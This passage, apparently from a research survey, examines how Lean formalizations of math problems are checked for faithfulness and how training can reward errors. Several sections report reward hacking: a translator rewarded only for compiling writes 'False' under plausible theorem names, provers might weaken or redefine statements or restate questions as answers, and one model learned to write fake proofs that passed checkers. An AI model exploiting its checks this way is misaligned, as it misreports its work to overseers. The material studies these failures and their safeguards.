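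The round trip can catch an error in the first translation if the back-translator writes the likely meaning instead of the literal one. For example, `vacuous` assumes that a prime is less than 2, but a careless back-translator might write "greater than 2". The second formalization would then be correct and disagree with the first. Comparing paraphrases therefore detects different errors from comparing formalizations, and a system that already has the paraphrase can do both.

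Separately, Amrollahi and colleagues had another model compare each rule with its paraphrase. It labeled the two unrelated or contradictory 1.4 to 2.5 times as often for rules that failed the equivalence check as for rules that passed. The equivalence check is therefore informative, but for Claude's wildlife translations, 24% of the rules that passed still had a mismatched paraphrase. The method is also harder to use on Lean statements, because no program can decide in general whether two of them are equivalent.

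### When an extra check makes things worse

A system that revises every rejected translation can turn a good one into a bad one. Xu, Quan and Freitas (2026) analyse this risk mathematically in *Reasoning without Gold Standards*. In the loop they consider, a model writes a formalization and revises it until it passes all of a set of imperfect checks or the budget runs out.

Let $c$ be the share of problems for which the loop returns a correct formalization that passes all its checks, and $w$ the share for which it returns a wrong one that passes. Now add another check, which rejects a share $f$ of those correct formalizations and accepts a share $m$ of the wrong ones. If the sequence of candidates stays the same, the new share $w'$ of wrong formalizations that pass satisfies

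$$m w \leq w' \leq w + c f.$$

The upper bound allows for correct formalizations that the new check rejects, after which the loop may accept a later candidate that is wrong. A check that never rejects a correct formalization cannot raise the share of wrong results. If $c = 70\%$, $w = 20\%$, $f = 10\%$ and $m = 40\%$, the added check could lower that share to 8% or raise it to 27%.

Xu and colleagues also show how revision can damage a correct formalization. A check must first reject it by mistake. A harmful revision can then survive because no check covers what it changed, because the relevant check misses the change, or because the system gives priority to progress with the proof assistant over the judges' warnings. In the last case, the original may have expressed the right claim in code that did not compile, while the revision compiles but expresses a different claim.

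Xu and colleagues tested the theory on ProofNet and miniF2F in Lean and on two sets of everyday and logical reasoning problems in Isabelle. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote the formalizations, and GPT-5.4-mini judged the symbols, the individual statements, the coverage of the source and the chain of reasoning. The check on individual statements filtered out the most errors of meaning. They had also predicted the effect of removing each check in turn, and no result contradicted those predictions. In every case they traced where a correct formalization became wrong, the error arose in one of the ways the theory describes.

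The bounds are theorems and do not depend on these experiments. The measured faithfulness is less certain, because DeepSeek-V4-Flash both wrote the formalizations and judged whether the final ones were faithful. If it misunderstood a statement the same way in both roles, it would count an unfaithful formalization as faithful.

The theory suggests that false rejections are more serious for strong translators. Suppose a system returns correct statements for 97% of problems and wrong ones for 1%. Adding a judge that rejects 10% of the correct statements can remove at most that 1%, but if the system rewrites whatever the judge rejects, the share of wrong statements could in the worst case rise to 10.7%. A developer can avoid this risk by sending rejected statements to an expert or by discarding them, though discarding them loses some good training problems.

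## Proving a translation equivalent to a trusted statement

A language-model judge's verdict comes without a checkable proof. When a benchmark has a reference statement, a developer can instead try to prove in Lean that the new translation (the candidate) implies the reference and that the reference implies the candidate. If both proofs succeed, the two statements are logically equivalent.

### Proofs in both directions

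Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking and Improving Autoformalization*, illustrate the test with a fact about groups: if a finite group has an even number of elements, some element other than the identity is its own inverse. One version writes the hypothesis with `Even`, the other with a remainder. To derive the second version from the first, a program assumes the first by closing it with `sorry`:

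```lean
theorem with_even {H : Type*} [Group H] [Fintype H]
    (hEven : Even (Fintype.card H)) : ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x⁻¹ = x := by
  sorry

theorem with_remainder {H : Type*} [Group H] [Fintype H]
    (hRem : Fintype.card H % 2 = 0) : ∃ x : H, x ≠ 1 ∧ x⁻¹ = x := by
  have key : Even (Fintype.card H) := by exact?
  exact with_even key
```

The tactic `exact?` searches Mathlib and the local hypotheses for a fact that closes the goal. Here it only has to find that a number with remainder 0 on division by 2 is even. The proof in the other direction is just as short, so the pair passes.

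Dropping a condition makes one direction of the equivalence unprovable. Let the reference be `faithful`, the theorem that every prime greater than 2 is odd, and the candidate be `dropped`, which omits "greater than 2". The reference follows from the candidate in one step, `exact dropped p hp`. Deriving the candidate from the reference would require proving that every prime is greater than 2, which is false, so the pair fails the equivalence check.

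The test is less reliable when the candidate is still true without the condition. Axler's exercise about linear maps also holds in infinite dimensions, so a prover can ignore the reference and prove the version that omits the finite-dimension condition directly from Mathlib.

### Why any two theorems imply each other

An implication is true whenever its conclusion is true. Any two theorems that a prover can prove are therefore equivalent in the logical sense, however unrelated they are. Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues (2026), in *SemantEq*, give the example of two facts in Mathlib, that 5 is prime and that $\sqrt 2$ is irrational:

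```lean
example : Nat.Prime 5 ↔ Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) :=
  ⟨fun _ => irrational_sqrt_two, fun _ => Nat.prime_five⟩
```

Each underscore marks an assumption that the proof never uses. Two false statements are also equivalent, because a false assumption implies everything. A stronger prover makes the problem worse, since it can prove or disprove more statements outright.

Definitional equality, Lean's built-in notion of equality, is far too strict to use instead. Lean checks it by unfolding definitions and computing. For a natural number `n`, this check accepts `n + 0` as equal to `n`, but not `0 + n`. A useful test has to accept more equivalences than this without treating every pair of theorems as equivalent.

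### BEq and BEq+

BEq (bidirectional extended definitional equivalence) is the compromise that Liu, Zheng and colleagues propose. Fix a set $\mathcal{R}$ of permitted proof steps. Write $P \leftarrow_U Q$ if some sequence of these steps turns $Q$ into a statement definitionally equal to $P$. Then

$$P \sim_B Q \iff P \leftarrow_U Q \ \text{ and } \ Q \leftarrow_U P.$$

If $\mathcal{R}$, the set of permitted tactics, is empty, BEq is the same as definitional equality. In practice $\mathcal{R}$ contains eleven tactics: `apply`, `cases'`, `constructor`, `exact`, `exact?`, `ext`, `have`, `intro`, `intros`, `rw` and `use`. To check $P \leftarrow_U Q$, the program assumes $Q$ and tries `exact?` on $P$. If that fails, a language model with 20 billion parameters generates up to 16 short proofs with the permitted tactics, and at least one must compile and use $Q$.

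BEq+, from Poiroux and colleagues, replaces the language model with a fixed procedure that runs on an ordinary processor. To derive $P$ from $Q$, it tries three strategies in order:

1. It runs `exact?` and accepts the result only if the proof uses $Q$.
2. It matches the conclusion of $P$ with that of $Q$, using `apply` or the more flexible `convert`, which turns any differences into new goals. Automatic tactics such as `tauto` and `simp_all_arith!` then have to prove whatever remains.
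3. It adds the conclusion of $Q$ as an intermediate claim, proves it with $Q$, and tries to finish the proof of $P$ from there.

Both methods limit how a proof proceeds, but neither fully prevents it from ignoring the assumption. This proof uses only tactics that BEq permits:

```lean
theorem five : Nat.Prime 5 := by sorry

theorem root : Irrational (Real.sqrt 2) := by
  have h := five
  exact irrational_sqrt_two
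```

The proof mentions `five` but doesn't use it. Li and colleagues point out that BEq checks for the assumption's name in the proof text, while BEq+ does so only in its first strategy. In the other two, the automatic tactics may prove the goal from the library alone. *AIProver* (2026) reports that BEq+ therefore accepts a special case of an easy reference theorem as equivalent to it. The version `weakened`, about primes between 2 and 10, is the kind of candidate BEq+ might wrongly accept, because a prover can prove the full theorem without it.

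### A faithful translation that fails

Limiting the proof steps also leads to rejections of faithful translations. Suppose a problem says that a sequence is unbounded if each term exceeds the previous one by at least 1. One formalizer numbers the terms from 0 and another from 1:

```lean
theorem from_zero (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ n, a n + 1 ≤ a (n + 1)) :
    ∀ M : ℝ, ∃ n, M < a n := by
  sorry

theorem from_one (a : ℕ → ℝ) (h : ∀ n ≥ 1, a n + 1 ≤ a (n + 1)) :
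    ∀ M : ℝ, ∃ n ≥ 1, M < a n := by
  intro M
  obtain ⟨n, hn⟩ :=
    from_zero (fun n => a (n + 1)) (fun n => h (n + 1) (by omega)) M
  exact ⟨n + 1, by omega, hn⟩
```

A mathematician would regard these as the same claim. But deriving `from_one` from `from_zero` requires applying `from_zero` to the sequence `fun n => a (n + 1)`, which appears in neither statement. BEq+ has no step for constructing such a sequence, so it would very probably reject the pair. BEq might accept it if its language model produced this sequence. Li and colleagues suggest that their own search misses some equivalent pairs because proving them equivalent requires constructing new objects.

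### Agreement with human labels

Liu and colleagues tested BEq on 200 translations of ProofNet exercises, each paired with its reference. Experts judged 70 pairs equivalent. BEq accepted 51 of these and none of the other 130. `exact?` found 47 of the 51 without the language model. A vote among 16 answers from the language model DeepSeek-V2.5 found 60 of the equivalent pairs, but it also accepted 25 pairs that were not equivalent.

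Requiring proofs in both directions made a large difference. When Liu and colleagues required only one direction and used `exact?` alone, the test accepted 16 wrong pairs and 48 correct ones.

Poiroux and colleagues built a larger test, ProofNetVerif, with 3,752 translations that people had labelled faithful or unfaithful to the English. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* (2025) reports a separate test of BEq on two smaller sets. In the table, precision is the share of pairs accepted by the method that people also accepted, and recall is the share of correct pairs that the method accepted.

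| Method | Test set | Pairs | Labelled correct | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BEq | ProofNet, Liu and colleagues | 200 | 70 | 100% | 72.9% |
| BEq | ProofNet, *GTED* | 93 | 49 | 100% | 16.3% |
| BEq | miniF2F, *GTED* | 205 | 122 | 98.3% | 46.7% |
| `exact?` only | ProofNetVerif | 3,752 | 1,142 | 100% | 30.9% |
| BEq+ | ProofNetVerif | 3,752 | 1,142 | 98.0% | 48.3% |

Precision is consistently high, although the 100% in the second row is based on only 8 acceptances. Recall ranges from 16% to 73%, so a rejection alone is weak evidence that a translation is wrong. Recall was also lower for longer references on ProofNetVerif, where BEq+ recognized 62.5% of the correct translations when the reference was shorter than 115 characters, but 29.6% when it was longer than 165.

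Low recall matters less for ranking translators than for judging single statements. Across 65 combinations of model and method, Poiroux and colleagues found a correlation of 0.974 between BEq+ scores and human-judged accuracy. BEq+ still underestimates accuracy, by an amount that varies between models. People accepted 45.1% of GPT-4o's translations and 12.0% of Llama 3 8B's, while BEq+ accepted 23.4% and 9.2%. BEq+ therefore ranks the two models correctly but shrinks the gap between them from 33 percentage points to 14.

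When only one direction is proved, the direction matters. If the candidate implies the reference, a proof of the candidate also solves the original problem, so the candidate is safe for rewarding a prover even if it is more general than necessary. If only the reference implies the candidate, the candidate may be weaker than the reference. *AIProver* gives half credit in either case, which makes sense for grading a translator but does not distinguish a harmless generalization from a statement that is too weak.

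### Checking how a proof uses its assumption

SemantEq addresses the problem of ignored assumptions by defining in advance which steps count as rephrasing. The allowed steps are logical rearrangement, changes of variables, simple weakenings such as dropping part of a conjunction, and rewriting with an equation or "if and only if" theorem from the library. The link between `Even` and remainder 0 in the group example is one such theorem. SemantEq treats two statements as equivalent if a chain of these steps leads from each to the other.

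The accompanying search program, SemantEq-Eval, inspects the proof term that Lean checks, rather than the tactic text. One of its audits repeats the proof without the assumption and rejects the proof if it still works. Another rejects proofs that reach the goal by deriving a contradiction.

Li and colleagues compared the program with BEq+ on 1,303 pairs from ProofNetVerif. They also reviewed the pairs that people had labelled correct, and changed 102 of those labels to "not equivalent".

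| Labels | Equivalent pairs | SemantEq-Eval, right / wrong acceptances | BEq+, right / wrong acceptances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 471 | 242 / 0 | 230 / 8 |
| After the review | 369 | 242 / 0 | 228 / 10 |

SemantEq-Eval's recall rises from 51.4% to 65.6% between the two rows, although it accepts no additional pairs, because the review removed pairs that SemantEq-Eval had missed. In 88 of the 102 cases, the pair was reviewed because SemantEq's own programs failed to certify it. A person made every final decision, but the original labels give the more independent estimate. SemantEq-Eval's lead over BEq+ is small under both sets of labels.

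The difference is much larger on 100 non-equivalent pairs that Li and colleagues assembled to expose these weaknesses. BEq+ accepted 54 of them and SemantEq-Eval accepted none. BEq+ accepted all 18 pairs in which one statement was the other plus an easily proved claim. The set includes every pair that BEq+ was known to get wrong on the benchmark, so 54% is not its normal error rate.

Audits are necessary because a strong language model can write compiling proofs of equivalence for statements that are not equivalent. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to prove both directions of 407 equivalent pairs and 104 pairs that their review had found non-equivalent. With two of four prompts, its proofs compiled in both directions for 43 and 45 of the 104. A second program, SemantEq-ProofAudit, accepted none of the 104, and with the best prompt it accepted 330 of the 407 equivalent pairs (81.1%). The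 zero is weaker evidence than it seems, since most of the 104 pairs came up for review partly because this program had not certified them in both directions. The gain in recall over SemantEq-Eval is more informative, because giving SemantEq-Eval 8.9 times as much computing time added at most three pairs, while the language model could construct objects that the search could not.

Other recent methods measure similarity instead of searching for a proof. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ASSESS*, object that proof-based methods give no graded score when a proof fails. *Generalized Tree Edit Distance (GTED)* compares the statements' syntax trees. On the 205 miniF2F pairs, it found 71 of the 122 equivalent pairs, while BEq found 57, but it wrongly accepted 9 pairs and BEq only 1. Similar syntax is risky evidence of faithfulness, since `2 < p` and `p < 2` have almost the same tree.

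### Missing and mistaken references

Most training problems have no reference statement. If a problem had one, the developer could give it to the prover instead of a translation. Equivalence tests are therefore mainly useful for evaluating translators, and for training them on problems that experts have already formalized.

Liu and colleagues advise against using BEq on benchmarks with poor references, because a wrong reference can reverse the verdict. Their translator matched 18.2% of the ProofNet references in up to eight attempts. Some of the failures were translation errors, others were correct translations that BEq missed, and some may have been due to ProofNet's faulty references.

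### Agreement among several translations

Without a reference, a developer can compare several translations of the same problem. A program discards those that do not compile and groups the rest by logical equivalence. It then picks a statement from the largest group, because correct translations should be equivalent to each other and wrong ones should not.

Poiroux and colleagues used BEq+ to form the groups when they tested this method, which other researchers had proposed in 2024 for the proof assistant Isabelle. The method did no better than choosing the most frequent text or the text that overlaps most with the others, both of which take less computation. Poiroux's team limited it to 50 translations per problem because 50 statements already make 1,225 pairs. BEq+'s low recall may partly explain the poor result, since every equivalence it misses can split a group of correct translations.

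In the same experiments, BEq+ accepted at least one translation for 4.1% of problems with one attempt and for 40.5% with 1,000. The correct statement was often in the pool, but the program had no reliable way to pick it out, so a better way of choosing would be valuable.

Agreement among translations is misleading when they share an error. Suppose a model makes the same mistake in 60% of its translations of a problem and gets the other 40% right. If the samples are independent, taking more of them raises the wrong statement's chance of winning a majority from 68% with 5 translations to about 93% with 51.

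Using different models helps only if they make different mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues found that they often make the same ones. Some errors also come from the problem itself. The contest problem about 997 points omits the condition that the points are distinct, so several careful, literal translations could all omit it too and agree on a false statement. The round-trip check that Amrollahi and colleagues propose has the same limitation.

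Proving that two translations are not equivalent can be more useful than proving that they are, because it shows that at least one of them is unfaithful to any single reading of the problem. If a prover derives one from the other but disproves the converse, an expert can look for the condition that separates them. Failure to prove equivalence is weaker evidence of a difference, since a prover would probably also fail on the two versions of the theorem about sequences.

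## When the system writes or edits the statement it must prove

A prover that receives a fixed statement can benefit from a mistake in it only if someone else made the mistake. If the prover also writes the statement, or is allowed to edit it, training can reward it for introducing mistakes.

### Why a wrong translation can pay more

Suppose a system translates a problem into Lean, tries to prove its own translation, and receives a reward of 1 for a valid proof. If it proves a faithful translation on 5% of attempts, translating faithfully earns it 0.05 on average. The statement `True` would earn it 1 every time, as would `False` if the reward also counts disproofs.

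Adding a language-model judge reduces this incentive but may not remove it. Let $p$ be the chance of proving the faithful translation and $q$ the chance of proving an easier, wrong one. Let $f$ be the chance that the judge rejects the faithful translation and $m$ the chance that it accepts the wrong one. If both compile, the wrong translation pays more on average when

$$mq > (1-f)p.$$

With $f = m = 10\%$, close to the rough error rates of Zhang and colleagues' two judges, and $q = 1$, the wrong translation earns more reward on average whenever $p$ is below about 11%, as it often is for hard problems. In practice $m$ also varies with the kind of error, and training will favour the kinds that the judge misses most often.

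Program verification has the same problem. *SpecRL* (2026) describes a method for training models to write specifications, and warns that a vacuous specification that passes verification can score higher than a meaningful one that fails. The method therefore gives a reward of 0 for `ensures true`, which places no condition on a program's result, and for `requires false`, which rules out every input. It also gives 0 if the model changes the program or adds an `assume` statement.

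### Compilation with and without a judge

Developers can also train a translator on its own, without a prover. Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FormaRL*, gave a translator a reward of 1 if its output compiled and a judge, DeepSeek-V3, found it equivalent to the problem, and 0 otherwise. The translator practised on 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet without seeing their reference statements. For comparison, Huang and colleagues removed each check in turn and tested the resulting translators on ProofNet:

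| Checks in the reward | Output compiles | Judge finds it consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Compiler and judge | 35.58% | 57.14% |
| Compiler only | 100% | 0% |
| Judge only | 0.27% | 74.66% |

Without the judge, the translator learned to write the same simple statement whatever the problem was. This was its answer to an exercise about complex functions:

```lean
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
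```

The name sounds like the exercise, but the statement is just `False`. Without the compiler check, the translator copied the English text into its answer, and the judge usually accepted it.

The training method makes such a collapse easy. It compares four translations of a problem at a time, using the same advantage formula as Leanabell-Prover-V2. If three serious translations fail to compile and a trivial one succeeds, the trivial one gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58 each. Once all four are trivial, each earns a reward of 1 and every advantage is 0, so the reward does not move the translator back toward serious translations.

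The full reward prevented this collapse but not more ordinary errors. Huang and colleagues print a typical output of the translator trained with both checks. The exercise is to prove that a holomorphic (complex differentiable) function on an open set is constant if its imaginary part is constant. The translator wrote these hypotheses:

```lean
(h_f_holomorphic : ∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (U : Set ℂ), IsOpen U ∧
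  ∀ (w : ℂ), w ∈ U → ∃ (L : ℂ), ∀ (z1 z2 : ℂ),
    z1 ∈ U ∧ z2 ∈ U → (f z1 - f z2 = L * (z1 - z2)))
(h_im_constant : ∀ (z : ℂ), ∀ (w : ℂ), f z = f w → Im (f z) = Im (f w))
```

The part `IsOpen U ∧` asserts that every set of complex numbers is open. A set with a single point is not open, so the theorem is vacuously true. Replacing `∧` with `→` would make the theorem false, because the second hypothesis holds for every function and $f(z) = z$ would satisfy both without being constant.

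Huang and colleagues also checked whether the translator had learned to exploit its judge. Among sampled outputs that compiled, people accepted 38.8%, while a judge based on Qwen2.5-7B accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, an existing translator without this training, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%. The judge overrated both translators by about 12 percentage points, and Huang and colleagues take this as a sign that the translator had not learned to exploit the judge. But the rewards had come from DeepSeek-V3, not the Qwen-based judge, so the comparison could miss exploits that work only on DeepSeek-V3.

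Another of their tests partly fills that gap. DeepSeek-V3 accepted 26.7% of a FormaRL-trained translator's attempts on ProofNet, slightly less than GPT-4o (27.5%) and Qwen2.5-7B (31.8%). If the translator had learned to fool DeepSeek-V3, that model would probably have accepted more attempts than the other two. On new textbook problems, however, the translator's lead over RAutoformalizer was 2.4 points when Qwen2.5-7B judged the attempts and only 0.3 when DeepSeek-V3 did.

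The quality of the training judge matters too. When Qwen2.5-7B supplied the rewards, more of the translator's single attempts at the textbook problems compiled (28.5%, up from 18.6%). But only 41% of those that compiled passed the consistency check, compared with 52% after training with DeepSeek-V3. Qwen2.5-7B graded both translators, so the one trained on its rewards had a lower pass rate among compiled attempts even under its own grading.

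### Equivalence with a reference

A translator gets little reward for writing trivial statements if the reward requires equivalence with a trusted statement. In *StepFun-Formalizer*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) give a reward of 1 if a translation passes the BEq test against a reference statement and 0 otherwise. They run the test with `exact?` alone. On 320 translations, adding a language model to search for proofs had found only 3 more correct translations and had taken four times as long.

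This reward makes the translator reproduce errors in the references. ProofNet contains the companion exercise about a constant real part, which Wu and colleagues also use as a worked example in the prompt for creating training data:

```lean
theorem my_favorite_theorem {f : ℂ → ℂ} (Ω : Set ℂ) (a b : Ω)
  (h : IsOpen Ω) (hf : DifferentiableOn ℂ f Ω)
  (hc : ∃ (c : ℝ), ∀ z ∈ Ω, (f z).re = c) : f a = f b := sorry
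```

The translation follows the English closely, but the exercise is false as written. If Ω consists of two disjoint open discs and $f$ is 0 on one and $i$ on the other, then the real part of $f$ is 0 everywhere, but $f$ is not constant. The exercise needs Ω to be connected, which the hypothesis `(hΩ : IsConnected Ω)` would add. If the false version were the reference, a translator would earn 1 for copying the mistake and 0 for supplying the missing condition.

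miniF2F, ProofNet and PutnamBench supply about 22% of the statements in the listed training sources. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ReForm*, found errors of meaning in 16.4% of miniF2F's formal statements and 38.5% of ProofNet's, so the problem is probably not confined to one exercise.

Over 450 training steps, the average score of the smaller StepFun model rose from 25.8% to 30.3%. The score again measured BEq equivalence, so the gain shows closer agreement with references but doesn't independently confirm faithfulness. Wu and colleagues also tested the effect of filtering the translations that the model imitated before reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3 had removed 28% of them as contradictory, trivial or otherwise invalid. Training without the filter changed single-attempt scores by only 0.3 points on each of two benchmarks, up on one and down on the other.

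They also count it as an advantage that Kimina-Prover proved 4,940 of 10,000 StepFun translations and only 4,549 of those by Kimina's own translator. The higher count could reflect better translations, but a translator that made problems easier or contradictory would also score well. Developers who choose translators by how many of their statements a prover can prove bring back the incentive to write easy statements, even if the translator's own reward does not depend on proofs.

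### Training the critic or the translator

Peng, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *CriticLean*, applied reinforcement learning to the judge, which they call a critic. It earns 1 if its verdict matches an expert's label and its answer has the right format. Kimina's translator stays as it is and tries each problem repeatedly until a translation compiles and the critic accepts it. People checked the results on 50 competition problems:

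| Method | Correct translations |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 38% |
| Repeat until the translation compiles | 54% |
| Repeat until it compiles and the critic accepts it | 84% |

Here, people rather than another model measured the benefit of a faithfulness check, but the check was used only to select translations, not to train the translator. The 84% probably describes only the statements that the method returned, not all the problems it attempted. In a sample of 500 problems, the critic accepted a translation of only 12.6% on the first attempt and 52.8% within 200 attempts. If the 50 problems were similar, the method can't have translated 84% of them correctly. Developers of a training set may accept this loss, but the problems that drop out are likely the hardest to translate.

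Chen and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter critic from the same project to directly train a translator, ReForm, which writes a statement, criticizes it and revises it until it finds no more faults. The final statement earns a reward of 1 if it compiles and the critic judges it consistent with the problem. Each of ReForm's own critiques earns a reward of 1 if another model, Qwen3-235B, judges it accurate, which discourages ReForm from simply approving its own work.

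The training program adds up these rewards backwards from the final statement. The return for round $t$ is

$$G_t = \operatorname{clip}(r_t + \gamma G_{t+1},\, r_{\min},\, r_{\max}),$$

where $r_t$ is the reward in that round, $\gamma$ is a discount of at most 1, and the clip keeps the result between the smallest and largest possible rewards, here 0 and 1. Chen and colleagues introduced the clip to keep training stable, but it also closes a loophole. With $\gamma = 1$ and no clip, a correct statement after one accurate critique would give the first round a return of 2, while a correct statement after three would give it 4. The translator could earn more by deliberately starting with a wrong statement and criticizing it. With the clip, both returns are 1. Removing it lowered ReForm's score on PutnamBench from 57.3% to 48.9%.

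Removing the reward for critiques lowered that score to 52.1% and left the scores on miniF2F and ProofNet unchanged. None of the variants removed the consistency check from the reward for the final statement, so the experiment does not show what a reward for compilation and self-criticism alone would have produced.

Chen and colleagues use the critic to confirm their results and call it an independent judge, although it had supplied the training reward. Their main evaluation judge, Qwen3-235B, had also graded the critiques in training. Only the human reviewers had no part in the rewards. Goedel-Formalizer-V2, in the table, is a competing translator trained without these judges.

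| Translator | Benchmark | Critic used in training | Qwen3-235B | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReForm-8B | miniF2F | 92.2% | 87.7% | 86.1% |
| ReForm-8B | ProofNet | 69.4% | 65.6% | 69.4% |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B | miniF2F | 86.9% | 81.1% | not reported |
| Goedel-Formalizer-V2-8B | ProofNet | 54.8% | 47.3% | not reported |

The critic overrated ReForm by 6 points on miniF2F but matched human ratings on ProofNet. Its scores exceeded Qwen3-235B's by even more for Goedel-Formalizer-V2 than for ReForm. This looks more like leniency in the critic than a result of ReForm learning to exploit it.

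### A prover that repairs its target

In December 2025, Aleph attempted the 172 PutnamBench problems it had not yet solved. According to Logical Intelligence, it corrected the formal statements of 15 problems while working on their proofs. Aleph had access to both the English and the Lean versions, so it could notice a mismatch and propose a change. The company's staff checked each correction by hand, and PutnamBench's maintainers accepted all 15 into the official benchmark. In its previous run, the company had left out every problem whose statement Aleph had changed.

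The maintainers' approval is the best evidence that the repairs were right, since the company had an interest in the score. The run produced 137 new proofs. The company's account of their costs suggests that they included proofs of all 15 repaired problems, which would be 11% of the total.

A program can detect that a statement has changed, but not whether the change is a repair. Checking whether the new statement is logically weaker than the old one doesn't settle this. A false statement implies every other statement, so correcting one always weakens it, but a change that makes the theorem too easy weakens it too.

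The false version of `putnam_2017_b3`, with `f 1/2` in place of `f (1/2)`, shows how similar the two can look. Instead of restoring the brackets, a prover could notice that the series for $f(1)$ diverges and add a hypothesis that the sum of the coefficients converges:

```lean
(hs : Summable c)
```

The problem's condition $f(2/3) = 3/2$ already makes that sum diverge, so the new theorem is vacuous, even though the added hypothesis sounds like a technical condition that the formalizer forgot. A prover can therefore earn the reward without proving that anything is irrational. A reviewer has to compare both changes with the contest problem just as carefully and check that the new hypotheses are consistent.

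A prover's repairs are also a biased sample of a benchmark's errors. The prover has a reason to examine a statement it can't prove, but it may prove one weakened by an error at once, without checking it. Correcting only the errors that block its proofs will tend to raise its score, even if every correction is right.

### Answers and definitions in an editable file

Some problems require the prover to change part of the file. For a problem that asks for a number, function or set, *Formal Conjectures* supplies a separate definition with a blank answer, and the prover must fill it in and prove the theorem that uses it. For a yes-or-no question, the file states the claim itself, or its negation if the answer is no. This prevents Topaz's trick of submitting the claim as its own answer.

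Other answers still allow a similar trick. Suppose the question is to find the smallest prime above 100, which is 101. A solver could submit:

```lean
noncomputable def smallest.answer : ℕ := sInf {n | n.Prime ∧ 100 < n}

theorem smallest : IsLeast {n | n.Prime ∧ 100 < n} smallest.answer :=
  ⟨Nat.sInf_mem ⟨103, by norm_num, by norm_num⟩, fun _ h => Nat.sInf_le h⟩
```

The notation `sInf` here means the smallest member of the set, so the answer repeats the question. The proof only has to show that the set is not empty, and it does so with 103, which is not the correct answer. A developer can prevent this by requiring the answer to be a numeral, but no simple rule covers every answer that is a function or a set. The alternatives are to insert the correct answer in advance, have a person review the submitted one, or leave such problems out of the score.

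A solver with access to the whole file could also change a definition that the theorem uses:

```lean
def Big (n : ℕ) : Prop := False   -- originally 2 < n

theorem odd_of_big (p : ℕ) (hp : p.Prime) (h : Big p) : Odd p :=
  False.elim h
```

The theorem's text is unchanged, but the hypothesis `h` is now impossible. A check that compares only the theorem's text would accept this. The checker also has to compare every definition the theorem depends on, and allow changes only to the answer and the proof.

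*h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a language model edits a Lean file, sometimes for days. When the model submits the file, a separate validator checks the proof against the original statement and rejects unfinished steps and added assumptions. For some benchmarks it also accepts disproofs. One accepted attempt ran to 7,124 lines of proof, and a human reader could easily miss one altered definition in a file that long.

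### Evidence for the safeguards

Locking the statement, its definitions and any supplied answer gives the strongest guarantee, because a prover can't gain by changing them. This guarantee depends on a reliable checker. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026) reports that a model in training learned to write fake proofs that passed the existing checks. Its developers wrote a parser to detect these proofs and resumed training from an earlier point with the repaired reward. The cheating then largely stopped.

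Locking the statement need not lower a strong prover's score much. With GPT-5.5, h1 proved 670 of PutnamBench's 672 statements, and Moalla and colleagues describe those 670 as every solvable problem. If the scoring also rewards disproofs, a prover can earn reward by disproving a false statement instead of editing it. But locking a statement also preserves any errors already in it.

Separating the translator from the prover removes the translator's incentive to write easy statements, as long as proof rates don't affect how the translator is trained or selected. AlphaProof succeeded with statements from a separate Gemini model, which shows that this arrangement can work at scale, but not that it makes translations more faithful. A direct test would be to train one translator on proof success and another without it, then have people grade how faithfully each translates the same problems.

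A judge not used in training can reveal whether a translator has learned to exploit weaknesses in the training judge. Studies by Huang and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues found little sign of this, but both trained fairly small translators for a few hundred steps or a few passes over a small dataset. Longer training would give a translator more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. A second language model may share those weaknesses, so developers need people to grade a sample of the output as training continues.

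## Expert review and the formal statements of open problems

In November 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the prover Aristotle a Lean statement of a problem by Paul Erdős, and Aristotle proved it. Mathematicians then had to work out which problem Aristotle had solved, because Erdős had published two versions and the Lean statement also contained a mistake.

### Two versions of Erdős problem 124

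The problem is number 124 on erdosproblems.com, where the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects Erdős's problems. It starts with different whole numbers $d_1, \dots, d_r$ (the bases), each at least 3, that satisfy

$$\frac{1}{d_1-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{d_r-1} \geq 1.$$

The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the bases, with each power of each base used at most once. The bases 3, 4 and 7 meet the condition exactly, since 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. For these bases, 23 = (9 + 1) + (4 + 1) + (7 + 1) is such a sum.

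This sum uses the number 1 three times, once as the zeroth power of each base. If the rules allow that, the problem is easy. List the powers of all the bases in increasing order and take any power $x > 1$ in the list. For each base $d$, let $d^m$ be its smallest power that is at least $x$. The smaller powers of $d$ add up to

$$\frac{d^m - 1}{d-1} \geq \frac{x-1}{d-1}.$$

The condition on the bases ensures that the powers below $x$ add up to at least $x - 1$. So if sums of the earlier powers reach every number up to their total $S$, then adding $x$, which is at most $S + 1$, reaches every number up to $S + x$. Every whole number is therefore such a sum, not just the large ones.

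Without the zeroth powers, each base contributes 1 less and the argument no longer works. That version is harder, and it also requires that the bases have no common factor, because if all the bases were even, for example, every sum would be even too.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution*, a thread on the Lean community's forum, Nguyễn (2025) announced Aristotle's proof and asked whether it was a big deal. Within an hour, the number theorist Kevin Buzzard replied that someone who knew the Erdős problems first had to confirm the statement, and that someone also had to check the literature for an existing solution. About three hours after the announcement, Bloom replied that Aristotle had correctly proved the easier version, but that its proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder one. Erdős and three coauthors had asked the harder version in a 1996 paper, and Erdős alone had asked the easier one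 in two problem collections in 1997. Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder version in 1997 too and miswritten it.

The Lean statement had a different mistake. According to *Formal Conjectures*, the project that supplied the statement, it included an unintended extra hypothesis, but Aristotle's proof did not rely on it, so the mistake did not affect the result. The missing conditions came from Erdős's own wording in 1997, so even a perfect translation of that wording would have lacked them.

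Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, part of the repository's documentation, now lists both versions. Without type conversions, they are:

```lean
-- zeroth powers allowed
∀ D : Finset ℕ, (∀ d ∈ D, 3 ≤ d) → 1 ≤ ∑ d ∈ D, (d - 1)⁻¹ →
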